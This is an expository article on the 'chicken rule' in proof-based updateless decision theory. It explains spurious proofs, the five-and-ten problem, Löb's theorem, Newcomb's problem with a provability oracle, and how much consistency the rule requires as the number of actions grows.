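# The chicken rule: agents that take any action they can prove they will not take

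## How an agent that proves facts about itself can mislead itself, and the rule meant to stop it

The chicken rule is a clause in the program of an idealised agent that makes decisions by proving theorems about what follows from each of its possible actions. Under the rule, if the agent can prove that it will not take some action, it takes that action at once. Vladimir Nesov and Vladimir Slepnev introduced the clause in 2011, under the name "playing chicken with the universe". The rule is meant to keep the agent from proving in advance what it will do. An agent that can prove this can also prove worthless statements about the actions it will not take, and may then act on them.

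The rule is part of work on Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT), which says an agent should choose by what follows from its program giving each possible output. This differs from what the agent's movements cause, because other parts of the world may depend on the same program. For example, a predictor may have read the source code, or a copy of the agent may face the same choice elsewhere. Dai left open how the agent works out what follows from each output, and Slepnev proposed that it search for proofs.

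### An agent inside the world it reasons about

*What a reduction of “could” could look like* (Slepnev, 2010) sets up the problem with two short computer programs. The world program, U, runs the agent program, A, which returns an action. U then returns a number, the utility. Neither program takes input or uses randomness, so A can return only one action and U can return only one utility. A has the source code of both programs. The programmer's task is to write A so that U returns as high a number as possible, for many different versions of U, without knowing beforehand which one A will face.

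Slepnev's agent A searches proofs up to some maximum length for theorems of the form "if A takes a, the utility is u". When the search ends, A takes the action in the theorem with the largest u.

A simpler method, which works when every call to A is explicit, is to delete the call to A in U's code, put each action there in turn, run the results and compare them. *Controlling Constant Programs* (Nesov, 2010) describes a case where this fails because U also contains a second program that computes the same output as A from quite different code, as a predictor might. Replacing the explicit call then leaves the prediction unchanged, so the agent misses part of what its choice determines. An agent that searches for proofs can prove that the two programs agree and take both into account, but to do this it has to reason about its own output like any other mathematical fact.

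### Proof, truth and Löb's theorem

A formal system, S, consists of axioms and rules for deriving statements from them. A proof in S is a finite list of statements that a machine can check, line by line, against the axioms and rules. S is usually Peano arithmetic (PA), whose axioms describe the natural numbers and cover counting, addition, multiplication and induction. Since numbers can encode programs, "A returns 5" can be written as a statement of arithmetic, which PA may or may not prove.

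S is consistent if it never both proves and refutes the same statement. An inconsistent system proves every statement (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*). S is sound if everything it proves is true. Every sound system is consistent, but a consistent system can be unsound. A comment under Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) gives the example of PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent". By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. It therefore cannot refute the new axiom, so the enlarged system is consistent if PA is. The enlarged system is not sound, because the new axiom is false.

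A model of PA is a mathematical structure in which all of PA's axioms hold. The ordinary natural numbers are one such model. Other models also contain "infinite" elements, which are larger than every ordinary number. In some of these models, the statement "PA is inconsistent" holds because an infinite element satisfies PA's formula for being the code number of a proof of a contradiction.

Many of the agents in this literature have a provability oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers, in one step, whether S proves a given statement. For example, if PA is consistent, the oracle answers no when asked whether PA proves 2 + 2 = 5. No real program can do this for every statement, but assuming an oracle makes it possible to ignore how long a proof search takes.

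The last tool is Löb's theorem. Let □p mean "S proves p". If S proves "if □p, then p", then S proves p. So S can prove that its proofs are reliable only for statements it proves anyway. *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) illustrates this with 2 + 2 = 5. Suppose PA proved that 2 + 2 = 5 has no proof in PA. Since PA also refutes 2 + 2 = 5, this is equivalent to proving "if 2 + 2 = 5 has a proof, then 2 + 2 = 5". By Löb's theorem, PA would then prove 2 + 2 = 5. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove that even a plain falsehood like 2 + 2 = 5 is unprovable.

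### True statements that are no use

In formal logic, "if p, then q" is false only when p is true and q is false, so it is true whenever p is false. Suppose that A takes action 1. Then "if A takes action 2, the utility is 0" is true. So is "if A takes action 2, the utility is a million", and so is the example in Slepnev's 2011 post, that another action would have made Santa appear. We can't learn from any of these statements what would happen if A took action 2.

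Requiring a proof of the conditional, rather than just its truth, does not remove the problem. If S proves that A does not take a, then adding one line to that proof gives a proof of "if A takes a, the utility is u", for any u. A spurious proof is a valid proof of such a statement that works only because A does not take a. Nesov pointed out in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (2012) that spurious proofs always exist for an agent that runs on an ordinary computer and eventually stops, because some proof, however long, establishes the agent's actual decision. At best, the agent decides before it finds that proof.

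Spurious proofs can harm an agent only by making an action look worse than it is. If taking 5 brings a utility of 5, but S proves "if A takes 5, the utility is a million", then A would take 5 and get 5. S would have proved a falsehood, which a sound system never does. Slepnev's 2010 post contains the general argument that the theorem the agent acts on has to be correct about the outcome, because the agent makes the theorem's premise true by acting on it.

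No such check applies to a value that is too low. If the agent proves that action a brings nothing, it avoids a, so the premise "A takes a" is false and the theorem is true. A commenter on the same post gave an example in which action 1 yields 1,000 and action 2 yields 5. An agent that accepts "action 1 brings 1" and "action 2 brings 5" will take action 2 and miss the 1,000, even though both statements will then be true.

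### The five-and-ten problem

The standard example is an agent that wants only money and must choose between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. U returns 5 if A takes the $5 and 10 if A takes the $10. The LessWrong wiki page *5-and-10* gives an informal version of the mistake: I am a money-optimiser, so if I choose the $5, it must be more money than the $10; therefore I should choose the $5. A proof-searching agent can make a formal version of this mistake in which every step is valid.

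*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) derives the error in nine lines. The agent searches for proofs in PA until it has one utility for each action, then takes the action with the higher utility. Suppose it tries the utility 5 first for the action 5, and the utility 0 first for the action 10. PA proves each of the following lines, where the arrow means "if ..., then" and the star marks a step discussed later.

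1. A = 5 → U = 5. This follows from the code of U alone.
2. □(A = 5 → U = 5). Line 1 has a proof, and PA can confirm that it has.
3. (\*) A finds the proof of "A = 5 → U = 5".
4. □(A = 5) → □(A = 5). This is trivial, and it introduces the assumption that PA proves A = 5.
5. □(A = 5) → □(A ≠ 10). An agent that takes 5 does not take 10.
6. □(A = 5) → □(A = 10 → U = 0). A false premise implies anything.
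7. (\*) □(A = 5) → A finds the proof of "A = 10 → U = 0".
8. □(A = 5) → A = 5. With a 5 and a 0 to compare, the agent takes 5.
9. A = 5. This follows from line 8 by Löb's theorem.

If PA is sound, the agent takes the five dollars. It has proved that if it takes the ten, it gets nothing, and this theorem is true because the agent does not take the ten.

The argument depends on the starred lines, each of which infers "A finds that proof" from "a proof exists". PA can make this inference only with information about the order in which A searches. Line 7 requires that a proof of "A = 10 → U = 0", if there is one, comes before any proof that gives the ten another value. "A = 10 → U = 10" also has a proof, and an agent that found that proof first would take the ten. Benson-Tilsen observed that the starred steps cannot be available for every search order. If they were, the same argument with the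 two actions exchanged would prove A = 10, and PA would be inconsistent.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, reached the same result for an agent without an oracle. Their agent searches for a long but limited time for a proof of a joint statement, "if A takes 5 the utility is x, and if A takes 10 the utility is y", with x and y drawn from 0, 5 and 10. If it finds one with x greater than y, it takes 5. Otherwise it takes 10 by default. Let P be the joint statement with x = 5 and y = 0. If P had a proof, the agent would find it and take 5, and that would make P true, the first half because taking 5 does yield 5 and the second because the agent does not take 10. This reasoning can be formalized in the agent's proof system, so the system proves "if □P, then P", and by Löb's theorem it proves P. The agent therefore always takes the 5 if it has enough time to find this proof, so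 giving it more time does not prevent the mistake.

Demski and Garrabrant conceded that they had tilted the example by making 10 the default. An agent that accepts any pair of proofs, shortest first, takes the ten, because the honest proofs are very short. That safety depends on a simple world. Replace U with a program that provably behaves in the same way but is much harder to analyse, and the honest proofs grow longer. The spurious ones hardly grow, since they bypass the workings of U, and at some point the agent meets them first. (A remedy that came later is to choose the search order on purpose, so that the agent looks for good outcomes before bad ones.)

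### The rule and the diagonal trick

One reader of Slepnev's 2011 post suggested that the agent filter out spurious proofs by discarding "if p, then q" whenever S has a proof of "not p", or of q, that is shorter than the shortest proof of the conditional. Slepnev replied that others had already proposed this on a decision theory mailing list, and that he could defeat it by altering the formal system to make some proofs longer than others. Any guarantee would then depend on the details of how the system lists its proofs. Nobody had a general way to tell spurious conditionals from legitimate ones.

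The chicken rule does without that distinction. In Slepnev's version the agent has a provability oracle for S and works in three steps.

1. If S proves that A does not take some action a, return a.
2. Otherwise, for every action a, find a utility u such that S proves "if A takes a, the utility is u". If some action has no such proof, give up.
3. Return the action with the highest utility found in step 2.

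Step 1 is the chicken rule. In a comment under the post, Nesov recalled stating it explicitly in April 2011 as "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". The setting then had no oracles, and he was not sure that anyone had published a proof using the condition. In December Slepnev circulated a thought experiment with an oracle, and Nesov pointed out that the rule gave a much nicer result there. Slepnev wrote it up on 18 December with the instruction "Play chicken with the universe". The phrase refers to the game in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses.

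Step 1 uses an old trick from logic, which Nesov's 2012 essay explains through the halting problem. Suppose there were a Universal Predictor, an algorithm that correctly decides whether any given program halts or runs forever. Someone could then write a program that runs the Predictor on itself and does the opposite of the result. It loops forever if the answer is "halts" and stops if the answer is "runs forever". Either answer is wrong, so no Universal Predictor can exist. Logicians call this construction diagonal, which is why Nesov calls the rule "the diagonal step".

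The same step also works against predictors that do exist, with a different result. A predictor that is not universal need not always answer. If it never errs, and the agent would falsify any forecast of its action, it gives no forecast. In the chicken rule, the predictor is S, the agent's own reasoning system. If S proved that A will not take a, A would take a, and S would have proved a falsehood. A sound S therefore contains no such proof, and step 1 never fires. The agent still has one fixed output, but S cannot prove what it is.

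The agent can still prove and act on conditional statements such as "If A takes 10, the utility is 10", because this follows from the code of U without any premise about what A will do. S therefore can prove the consequences of an action even though it cannot prove which action the agent will take, and this makes it possible to prove that the agent chooses well in Newcomb's problem.

The chicken rule blocks the nine-line derivation. Suppose the agent checks the action 10 first in step 1. Lines 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6 still hold, and by line 5, if PA proves that A takes 5, it also proves that A does not take 10. An agent with the chicken rule responds to that second proof by taking 10. PA therefore proves "if PA proves A = 5, then A = 10" instead of line 8, "if PA proves A = 5, then A = 5", and Löb's theorem no longer applies.

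## Newcomb's problem for an agent with a provability oracle

In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces two boxes and may take either the second box alone or both. The first box always contains $1,000. A predictor that has studied the agent has already put $1,000,000 in the second box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expects the agent to take both. The contents are now fixed, so taking both boxes always brings $1,000 more than taking only the second, which is why many decision theorists recommend it. But if the predictor is reliable, agents who take only the second box get $1,000,000, while agents who take both get $1,000.

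Slepnev tried the chicken rule on this problem in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. Action 1 is to take the second box alone, and action 2 is to take both. The world program is short:

```
U():
    box1 = 1,000
    if A() = 1:  box2 = 1,000,000   else:  box2 = 0
    if A() = 1:  return box2        else:  return box1 + box2
```

The predictor is the first call to A. It runs the agent's own program, so it is never wrong. The second call is the agent's actual choice. The three-step agent, written in the same way, is:

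```
A():
    for each action a:
        if S proves "A() ≠ a":  return a
    for each action a:
        find a number u such that S proves "if A() = a, then U() = u"
        if there is no such u:  give up
        value[a] = u
    return the action a with the highest value[a]
```

One reader asked what the point of A was, since a program that always returns 1 also gets the million. Slepnev replied that A works for many versions of U because A's code contains nothing about boxes or predictors. A would still get the million if someone scrambled the code of U, as long as S could prove the scrambled program equivalent to the original.

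### What the agent asks the oracle

A halting oracle correctly answers whether a given ordinary program ever stops. Slepnev's agent uses it only to find out what S proves. A program that lists the proofs in S and stops when it reaches a proof of a chosen statement will halt exactly when S proves that statement. The oracle also keeps step 2 from running forever, because the agent can first ask whether a search for any suitable u would succeed. For PA, a provability oracle is as powerful as a halting oracle. In *No one knows what Peano arithmetic doesn’t know*, Slepnev argued that a device that decides what PA proves can also decide which programs halt, since PA can prove that a program halts, by going through its steps, exactly when it does halt.

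A reader objected that this seems circular, because A calls the oracle, and no halting oracle can answer every question about programs that call that same oracle. Slepnev replied that A queries the oracle only about proof searches, which are ordinary programs, and never about whether A itself halts. The searches look for proofs of statements that mention A, so S needs some axioms about the oracle, but weak ones seem to be enough. For Newcomb's problem, S needs only the axiom that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. S can also contain a full definition of the oracle. Benja Fallenstein's 2015 tutorial *From halting oracles to modal logic* explains that PA can express "this program, given a halting oracle, stops and returns x", and can prove facts about such programs by working through their source code.

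### Why the agent takes one box

The proof has two lemmas.

**Lemma 1.** S proves "if A = 1, then U = 1,000,000" and "if A = 2, then U = 1,000".

If A returns 1, the second line of U puts 1,000,000 in box 2, and the third line returns the contents of box 2. If A returns 2, box 2 is empty and U returns 1,000 + 0. Both arguments follow the code of U, and the only fact they use about A is that it returns the same value every time U calls it.

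Lemma 1 does not determine what the agent does, because S might also prove spurious conditionals. Nesov gave the example "if A = 1, then U = 0", a proof of which would lead the agent to take both boxes.

**Lemma 2.** If S is sound, it proves no other utility for either action.

Suppose S proves "if A = 1, then U = 42". By Lemma 1, S also proves "if A = 1, then U = 1,000,000". U returns only one number, so S also proves A ≠ 1. But then step 1 makes A return 1, so S has proved a falsehood. (If A checks action 2 first, and S also proves A ≠ 2, then A returns 2 and the false theorem is A ≠ 2.) A sound system proves no falsehoods, so S does not prove that taking one box yields 42. The same argument works for every other wrong number, and for action 2.

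Since S is sound, step 1 never triggers. Step 2 finds 1,000,000 for one box and 1,000 for two, the only values it can find. Step 3 returns 1, and U returns 1,000,000.

Lemma 2 depends entirely on the chicken rule. Without step 1, S could prove A ≠ 1 and be right about it.

### Unsound rather than inconsistent

In the first version of the post, Slepnev wrote that a second utility for the same action would make S inconsistent, so the proof needed to assume only that S was consistent. Slepnev credited a reader called Misha with correcting this mistake.

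S is inconsistent only if it proves both A ≠ 1 and A = 1. In the argument for Lemma 2, S proves A ≠ 1 and A returns 1, but S may have no proof that A = 1. If A checks action 2 before action 1, S can prove that A reaches the check on action 1 and returns 1 only by proving that the check on action 2 failed, meaning that S has no proof of A ≠ 2. S would then have proved its own consistency, since an inconsistent S would prove everything, and a consistent S cannot do that. So S may have proved something false without contradicting itself. Slepnev changed "inconsistent" to "unsound".

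The change matters because the agent fails with some consistent systems, such as PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent". An agent that uses this system as S takes whichever action it checks second, whatever the payoffs. If it checks one-boxing first, it takes both boxes and gets 1,000. Lemma 2 needs less than full soundness, but consistency alone is enough only for the first action the agent checks.

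### The objection that the proof refutes itself

We have just proved that A returns 1, and therefore that A ≠ 2. But if S proves A ≠ 2, the agent returns 2. One commenter concluded that any system that can carry out the proof must be unsound, and that the proof was therefore worthless.

The objection assumes that we reason about the agent in the same system the agent uses. Let S be PA. Our proof assumes that PA is sound, which PA cannot prove but ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, can. Another commenter therefore suggested that the proof works in something like ZFC. ZFC then proves A ≠ 2, but this doesn't affect the agent, because step 1 depends only on what PA proves. ZFC also has a spurious proof of "if A takes both boxes, the utility is a billion", but the agent never uses proofs in ZFC.

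A programmer could write ZFC into the agent in place of PA. This new program would also take one box if ZFC is sound, but ZFC could not prove that it does, and we would need a stronger assumption to prove it ourselves. The commenter was right that S cannot prove A = 1. S proves the two conditionals in Lemma 1, but it cannot prove Lemma 2 without assuming that S is sound, because Lemma 2 lists statements that S does not prove, and so implies that S is consistent.

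UNC's *Generating a Theorem that is True but Unprovable* (2011), a handout for a theory of computation course, describes the same gap between two systems without any payoffs. Its example is a machine that halts only if a sound system L proves that the machine will not halt. The machine never halts, and we can conclude this while L cannot, because we assume from outside L that L is sound.

### What the rule guarantees

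The argument for Lemma 2 works for any U, not only the one in Newcomb's problem. If a sound S proved two different utilities for the same action, it would also prove that A does not take that action, and step 1 would make this false. So a sound S proves at most one utility for each action. If it proves one for every action, the agent takes the action with the highest utility. Slepnev described this as optimality relative to the agent's formal system, meaning that if S proves some action to be the best, the agent takes it.

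This guarantee does not say that the one utility S proves for an action is what the action would really bring. For the action the agent takes, it has to be, because S is sound. For the other actions, Lemma 2 rules out only a second value. In Newcomb's problem Lemma 1 does the rest, by showing that S proves the intended values, which leaves no room for wrong ones. Benson-Tilsen stated two conditions on U that secure this in general:

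- The utility depends only on the action, so any two agents that act alike get the same.
- For every action, PA proves the utility that the action really brings.

If both conditions hold and PA is sound, an agent with the chicken rule gets the highest utility available.

Because S cannot rule out any action, it also cannot prove some facts about the world. In Newcomb's problem, it cannot prove that the second box is full or that U = 1,000,000, since either would imply A ≠ 2. It can still prove that the second box is full if A takes one box. Nesov described such facts as unpredictable but still conditionally predictable.

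Equivalently, S remains consistent if we add the assumption "A = a", for any action a. We can therefore use S to reason about the consequences of each action without contradiction, including actions the agent never takes. A commenter on Slepnev's post at first thought that this solved a long-standing problem about counterfactuals, but later had doubts. Someone could get a similar result by replacing every copy of A in the world with an equivalent program that S cannot analyse, but finding all the copies would require already having solved the problem of how the world depends on A. The chicken rule does not require finding them. If S can prove that some other program always gives the same output as A, then S cannot rule out any action for that program either, because it could then rule out the same action for A.

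A different commenter proposed dropping step 1 and having the agent ignore any action that S proves it will not take, then choose the best of the remaining actions. The reply was that this gives up the guarantee. If S proved that A takes action 1, no other action would remain, so the agent would take action 1 because the laws of nature imply that it will, without comparing consequences to decide what it ought to do.

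### When S proves no utility for an action

Slepnev's agent gives up if S proves no utility for some action. This can happen in ordinary problems. Suppose that action 2 yields a utility of 5, and action 1 yields 10 if ZFC is consistent and 20 if it is not. PA cannot settle whether ZFC is consistent, even assuming that A takes action 1. So an agent that uses PA finds no single utility for action 1 and gives up, even though action 1 is better either way.

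More often the missing proofs concern other agents. Soares and Fallenstein noted in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* that PA may be too weak when the environment contains agents searching for proofs about what this agent will do. They saw a similar difficulty in environments that involve chance, where an action has no single outcome to prove.

One reader suggested that the agent count an action as worth 0 if S proves no utility for it. Slepnev agreed that this would work as a program but did not want to call the result optimal. Such cases often arise in games between players with different programs or payoffs, like some versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and Slepnev had no good solution for those.

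Giving up also complicates proofs about the agent, because it is in effect another possible output. S cannot prove A = 2 from A ≠ 1 unless it can also prove that the agent does not give up. *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents* (Nisan 2012) translates a version of the agent into arithmetic. Nisan remarked in the comments that Slepnev's original has three actions in a two-action game, if failing to act counts as one.

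### Problems that reward a particular algorithm

Benson-Tilsen's other condition fails when U depends on how the agent decides. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Newcomb’s Problem and Regret of Rationality* describes a being that rewards only people who list their options in English and choose the last in alphabetical order. Someone who picks the same option for another reason gets nothing. Slepnev set such problems aside as unfair. For any decision theory, someone can write a problem that punishes agents for using it, so losing on one is little evidence against the theory. A reader thought a problem that penalized the agent for the time or memory it used in deciding would be less arbitrary, and asked whether anyone was working on that. Slepnev knew only of a tentative proposal by Wei Dai and did not find it very convincing.

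Slepnev hoped that the problems in which the agent does not give up would roughly match the fair ones, in which only the action determines the utility, but he admitted he had no strong argument for this. The match is poor in both directions. The agent gives up on the problem about the consistency of ZFC, although that problem is fair. Yudkowsky's being poses an unfair problem, but if it pays this agent nothing whatever the agent does, S can easily prove that each action gives a utility of 0, so the agent chooses an action without giving up and gets 0.

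### Utilities that are real numbers

Step 3 also assumes that the agent can tell which of two utilities is higher. This is easy for whole numbers and fractions, which have a standard written form, but real numbers do not. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT*, a reply to Slepnev (who posts as cousin_it), pointed out that no general method decides whether two definitions pick out the same real number, even with an oracle. The order of two utilities may also depend on what A does. For example, if one utility is defined as "1 if A = 1, otherwise 3" and the other as 2, S cannot determine which is higher without proving something about A's choice.

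The proposed repair searches for lower bounds instead of exact values. The agent spends a fixed time t listing proofs of statements of the form "if A = a, then U ≥ u", where u is a rational number, and then takes the action with the highest u. This agent needs no chicken rule. In Newcomb's problem, if t is long enough, the agent finds a proof that one-boxing brings at least 1,000,000. The bound it acts on is therefore at least that high, and since S is sound, the bound is true of the action it takes. Only one-boxing brings that much, so the agent takes one box. A spurious proof that one-boxing brings at least 0 does no harm, because the higher bound replaces it.

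The drawback is the time limit, an arbitrary constant that Slepnev had introduced the oracle to avoid. Without the limit, there may be no highest provable lower bound for the agent to act on. If an action yields exactly π, for example, S can prove that it yields at least some fraction below π, but there is always a higher such fraction that S can also prove.

A commenter suggested that the agent instead look for upper and lower bounds on each action's utility, and act once the ranges no longer overlap. The post's author had already tried this and found a flaw. If S quickly proved A ≠ 1, it could then prove upper and lower bounds of 0 for one-boxing, and the agent would take both boxes. Adding the chicken rule removes the flaw, since a sound S then never proves A ≠ 1, and the author eventually accepted that the method could work. It needs no time limit, but the utilities must differ, because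 the ranges for two equally good actions never stop overlapping.

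## Several actions checked in order: how much consistency the rule needs

The proof that the agent takes one box assumed that S is sound. The chicken rule needs only a weaker assumption, and how weak it can be depends on how many actions the agent checks.

Suppose A has n possible actions and step 1 checks them in the order a₁, a₂, ..., aₙ, stopping at the first check that succeeds. The checks don't use U, so the results below about which checks succeed hold for every decision problem.

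### The action checked first

The check on a₁ succeeds exactly when S is inconsistent. An inconsistent S proves everything, including "A ≠ a₁", so the check succeeds. Slepnev proved the converse in a comment under *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*.

1. Suppose S proves A ≠ a₁.
2. S can check that proof line by line, so S also proves "S proves A ≠ a₁".
3. From the code of A, S proves "if S proves A ≠ a₁, then A = a₁".
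4. Lines 2 and 3 together give a proof in S of A = a₁.
5. S proves both A ≠ a₁ and A = a₁, so S is inconsistent.

Line 2 works because proofs are finite, so S can confirm that a proof exists whenever one does. S can't confirm in the same way that no proof exists, because that is a claim about infinitely many candidates.

### The action checked second

The same proof does not cover the later actions, although Slepnev's comment said it did. To prove A = a₂ as in line 4, S would first have to prove that the check on a₁ failed. The same problem made Slepnev replace "inconsistent" with "unsound" in the post. In the same thread, Nisan tried the case of two actions and reached only a weaker conclusion, and another commenter agreed that the gap was real.

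What S can prove is this:

1. Suppose S proves A ≠ a₂. As before, S can confirm that this proof exists.
2. From the code of A, S then proves "if S does not prove A ≠ a₁, then A = a₂".
3. Since S also proves A ≠ a₂, it follows in S that S does prove A ≠ a₁.
4. S can carry out the whole argument about a₁ given above, so it proves "if S proves A ≠ a₁, then S is inconsistent".
5. S therefore proves that S is inconsistent.

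The converse also holds. If S proves its own inconsistency, then S proves that it proves everything, including A ≠ a₁. So S proves that the check on a₁ succeeds and that A takes a₁, and therefore that A ≠ a₂.

So S proves A ≠ a₂ exactly when S proves its own inconsistency (□□⊥). This condition is weaker than inconsistency, because a consistent system can wrongly prove that it is inconsistent. Nisan stated it equivalently as the condition that S becomes inconsistent if we add the axiom "S is consistent".

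Nisan set out the two-action case as Lemma 1 of the 2012 post that translates the agent into arithmetic. The agent there can cooperate or defect, uses PA, and checks defection first. The lemma has four parts:

- If PA proves that the agent does not defect, PA is inconsistent.
- If PA is inconsistent, the agent defects.
- If PA proves that the agent does not cooperate, then PA with the added axiom "PA is consistent" is inconsistent.
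- If PA is consistent but becomes inconsistent with that axiom, the agent cooperates.

One commenter noticed that the lemma uses only the two lines of the agent's definition that contain the chicken rule, so it holds no matter how the agent compares payoffs afterwards.

### Every later action

Nisan's post ended by asking how to extend the agent to n actions. The thread under Slepnev's post left a similar question open, because one step of the proof there assumed that A must take one of two actions. The chicken rule itself doesn't need that assumption, and the two-action argument can be repeated for each action.

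The notation □ᵏ⊥ stands for □ applied k times to ⊥. Thus □¹⊥ means that S is inconsistent, □²⊥ that S proves its own inconsistency, and □³⊥ that S proves that S proves its own inconsistency. Each of these implies the next. In general, S proves A ≠ aₖ exactly when □ᵏ⊥ holds.

Suppose we have shown this for every action before aₖ. Then some earlier check succeeds exactly when □ᵏ⁻¹⊥ holds, and S can prove that equivalence. Suppose S proves A ≠ aₖ. S also proves that this proof exists, so it proves that A takes aₖ if all the earlier checks fail. Since S proves that A does not take aₖ, it proves that some earlier check succeeds. So S proves □ᵏ⁻¹⊥, which is what □ᵏ⊥ means. Conversely, if S proves □ᵏ⁻¹⊥, it proves that A takes one of the earlier actions and hence does not take aₖ.

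| If this holds | A does this |
|---|---|
| □⊥ (S is inconsistent) | takes a₁ |
| □²⊥ but not □⊥ (S is consistent but proves its own inconsistency) | takes a₂ |
| □ᵏ⊥ but not □ᵏ⁻¹⊥ | takes aₖ |
| not □ⁿ⊥ | compares utilities and takes the best action |

The post *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* has a notation for these conditions. For any system X, X+1 is X with the added axiom "X is consistent", X+2 is X+1 with the added axiom "X+1 is consistent", and so on. The check on a₁ fails if S is consistent, the check on a₂ fails if S+1 is consistent, and the check on aₙ fails if S+(n−1) is consistent. The last assumption implies the others, so an agent with two actions, as in Newcomb's problem or five-and-ten, needs S+1 to be consistent, and an agent with a hundred actions needs S+99 to be consistent.

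A commenter on that post conjectured that if PA+m is inconsistent, any decision theory can take at most m+1 different actions. The chicken rule reaches this limit. An agent that uses it with PA then takes one of the first m+1 actions on its list, depending on how early in the sequence the inconsistency appears.

If S is sound, all of these assumptions hold. A sound S is consistent, so "S is inconsistent" is false and S does not prove it. Then □²⊥ is also false, so S does not prove that either, and the same reasoning extends to any number of actions. Benson-Tilsen assumed soundness for this reason, but a much weaker assumption is enough. "S is inconsistent" is equivalent to the claim that a program searching the proofs of S for a contradiction halts. Each □ᵏ⊥ is also equivalent to a claim that some program halts. The rule is therefore safe for any number of actions if S never proves that a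 program halts when it actually runs forever, even if S proves other falsehoods.

### Five-and-ten with a false axiom

Let S be PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent", the consistent but unsound system introduced earlier. S proves a false halting claim. Suppose an agent uses S to choose between the five-dollar bill and the ten-dollar bill, checking 10 first and 5 second.

S contains all of PA, so any contradiction in PA is also a contradiction in S. S therefore proves from its extra axiom that S is inconsistent. It then proves that S proves A ≠ 10, that the check on 10 succeeds, and that A takes the ten. From this it proves A ≠ 5.

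The oracle reports what S actually proves. It answers no when asked whether S proves A ≠ 10, because S proves A = 10 and is consistent. It answers yes when asked whether S proves A ≠ 5, so the agent takes the five dollars.

In the nine-line derivation, an agent without the chicken rule lost five dollars because it compared a correct value with a spurious one. S proves the correct value of each bill here, but the chicken rule makes this agent act before it looks for those values, so it never compares them. It would still take the five if the ten were a million dollars, or if taking the five meant paying a fine.

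A different false axiom moves the failure further down the list. Let S be PA with the axiom "PA proves its own inconsistency". Then S proves □²⊥ about itself, so □³⊥ holds and the check on a₃ succeeds. The checks on a₁ and a₂ both fail, assuming PA is sound. (If the check on a₂ succeeded, PA would prove "if □²⊥, then □⊥", where □ means provability in PA, and by Löb's theorem PA would prove its own inconsistency.) An agent with two actions would be safe with this system, but an agent with three would take a₃ whatever the payoffs. So each additional action requires a strictly stronger assumption.

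This matters if someone extends the agent's axioms and verifies only that the result is consistent. It is not a practical worry for an agent that uses PA itself, since ZFC proves that PA is sound.

### Two ways to change the checks

One could try to avoid the longer list of assumptions by giving the agent a stronger system for each new check. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* is about a related agent that adds a consistency axiom after each failed proof search, so that later searches can prove that earlier ones failed. For the chicken rule, this would mean using S to check a₁, S+1 to check a₂, S+2 to check a₃, and so on.

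This repairs the step at which Slepnev's proof failed, but the agent still needs the same assumptions. S+1 proves that the check on a₁ failed. If S+1 also proved A ≠ a₂, it could then prove A = a₂ and would be inconsistent. So the check on a₂ now succeeds exactly when S+1 is inconsistent, which is the condition we already had. In the five-and-ten example, S+1 contains both "PA is inconsistent" and an axiom that implies the opposite, so it proves everything and the agent still takes the five.

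A better change is for A to ask the oracle whether S proves "A ≠ a" for at least one action a, instead of checking the actions one at a time. If S does, A goes through the proofs in S in a fixed order and takes the action ruled out by the first such proof it finds.

Plain consistency is then enough to ensure that S rules out no action. Suppose the first such proof rules out the action b. Only finitely many proofs come before it, so S can prove, by checking each one, that none of them rules out an action. S therefore proves that A takes b. Since S also proves that A does not take b, S is inconsistent. With this version of the rule and the false axiom "PA is inconsistent", step 1 finds no proof that rules out an action, S proves one utility for each bill, and the agent takes the ten.

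The trick is old. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem uses a sentence G that is true exactly when the system does not prove it. As the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* explains, Gödel needed only consistency to show that the system does not prove G, but he needed a stronger condition to show that it does not refute G. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser removed the need for the stronger condition by using a sentence about which of two proofs comes first.

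The modified rule also has a drawback. With the original rule, S proves that if S is inconsistent, A takes a₁. With the modified rule, A's action in that case depends on the order of S's proofs, and a consistent S cannot prove which action it would be.

### Why S cannot prove that the rule never fires

If S is sound, the original rule never fires. S cannot prove this, because it would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

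In the five-and-ten problem, the statement "A ≠ 5" can be a Gödel sentence. Suppose A checks 5 first. If S is consistent, that check fails, and A then takes the ten, either because the check on 10 succeeds or because A compares the two utilities. If S is inconsistent, A takes the five. This reasoning can be carried out in S, so S proves "A ≠ 5 if and only if S does not prove A ≠ 5", which is the defining property of Gödel's G. If S is consistent, "A ≠ 5" is therefore true but unprovable in S.

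A system slightly stronger than the agent's own can prove that the agent takes the ten. If the agent uses PA and checks 5 first, PA+1 is enough, because it proves that PA is consistent. If the agent checks 10 first, PA+1 cannot prove that the check on 5 fails, so the proof needs PA+2. The same two systems are enough in Newcomb's problem, with one-boxing in place of taking the ten, so proving that the agent one-boxes requires far less than the full strength of ZFC.

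A comment under *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* cites a theorem that, for each statement built only from □, ⊥ and the ordinary logical connectives, there is some n for which the assumption "not □ⁿ⊥" settles whether the statement is true. The behaviour of many proof-searching agents, including ones with the chicken rule, can be described by such statements. But no single n works for all such statements. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* constructs a problem in which the payoffs depend on what a system with this assumption, for a chosen n, can prove about the agent, and that system fails to prove which action the agent takes.

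### What the agent does where S is inconsistent

If S is consistent, it has models in which "S is inconsistent" holds. In these models, every statement, including A ≠ a₁, has a "proof" with an infinite code number, so the oracle answers yes to A's first question and A takes a₁.

S can formalize this reasoning, so it proves "if S is inconsistent, then A = a₁" for every U, even one in which a₁ is the worst action. Similarly, S proves "if S is consistent but proves its own inconsistency, then A = a₂".

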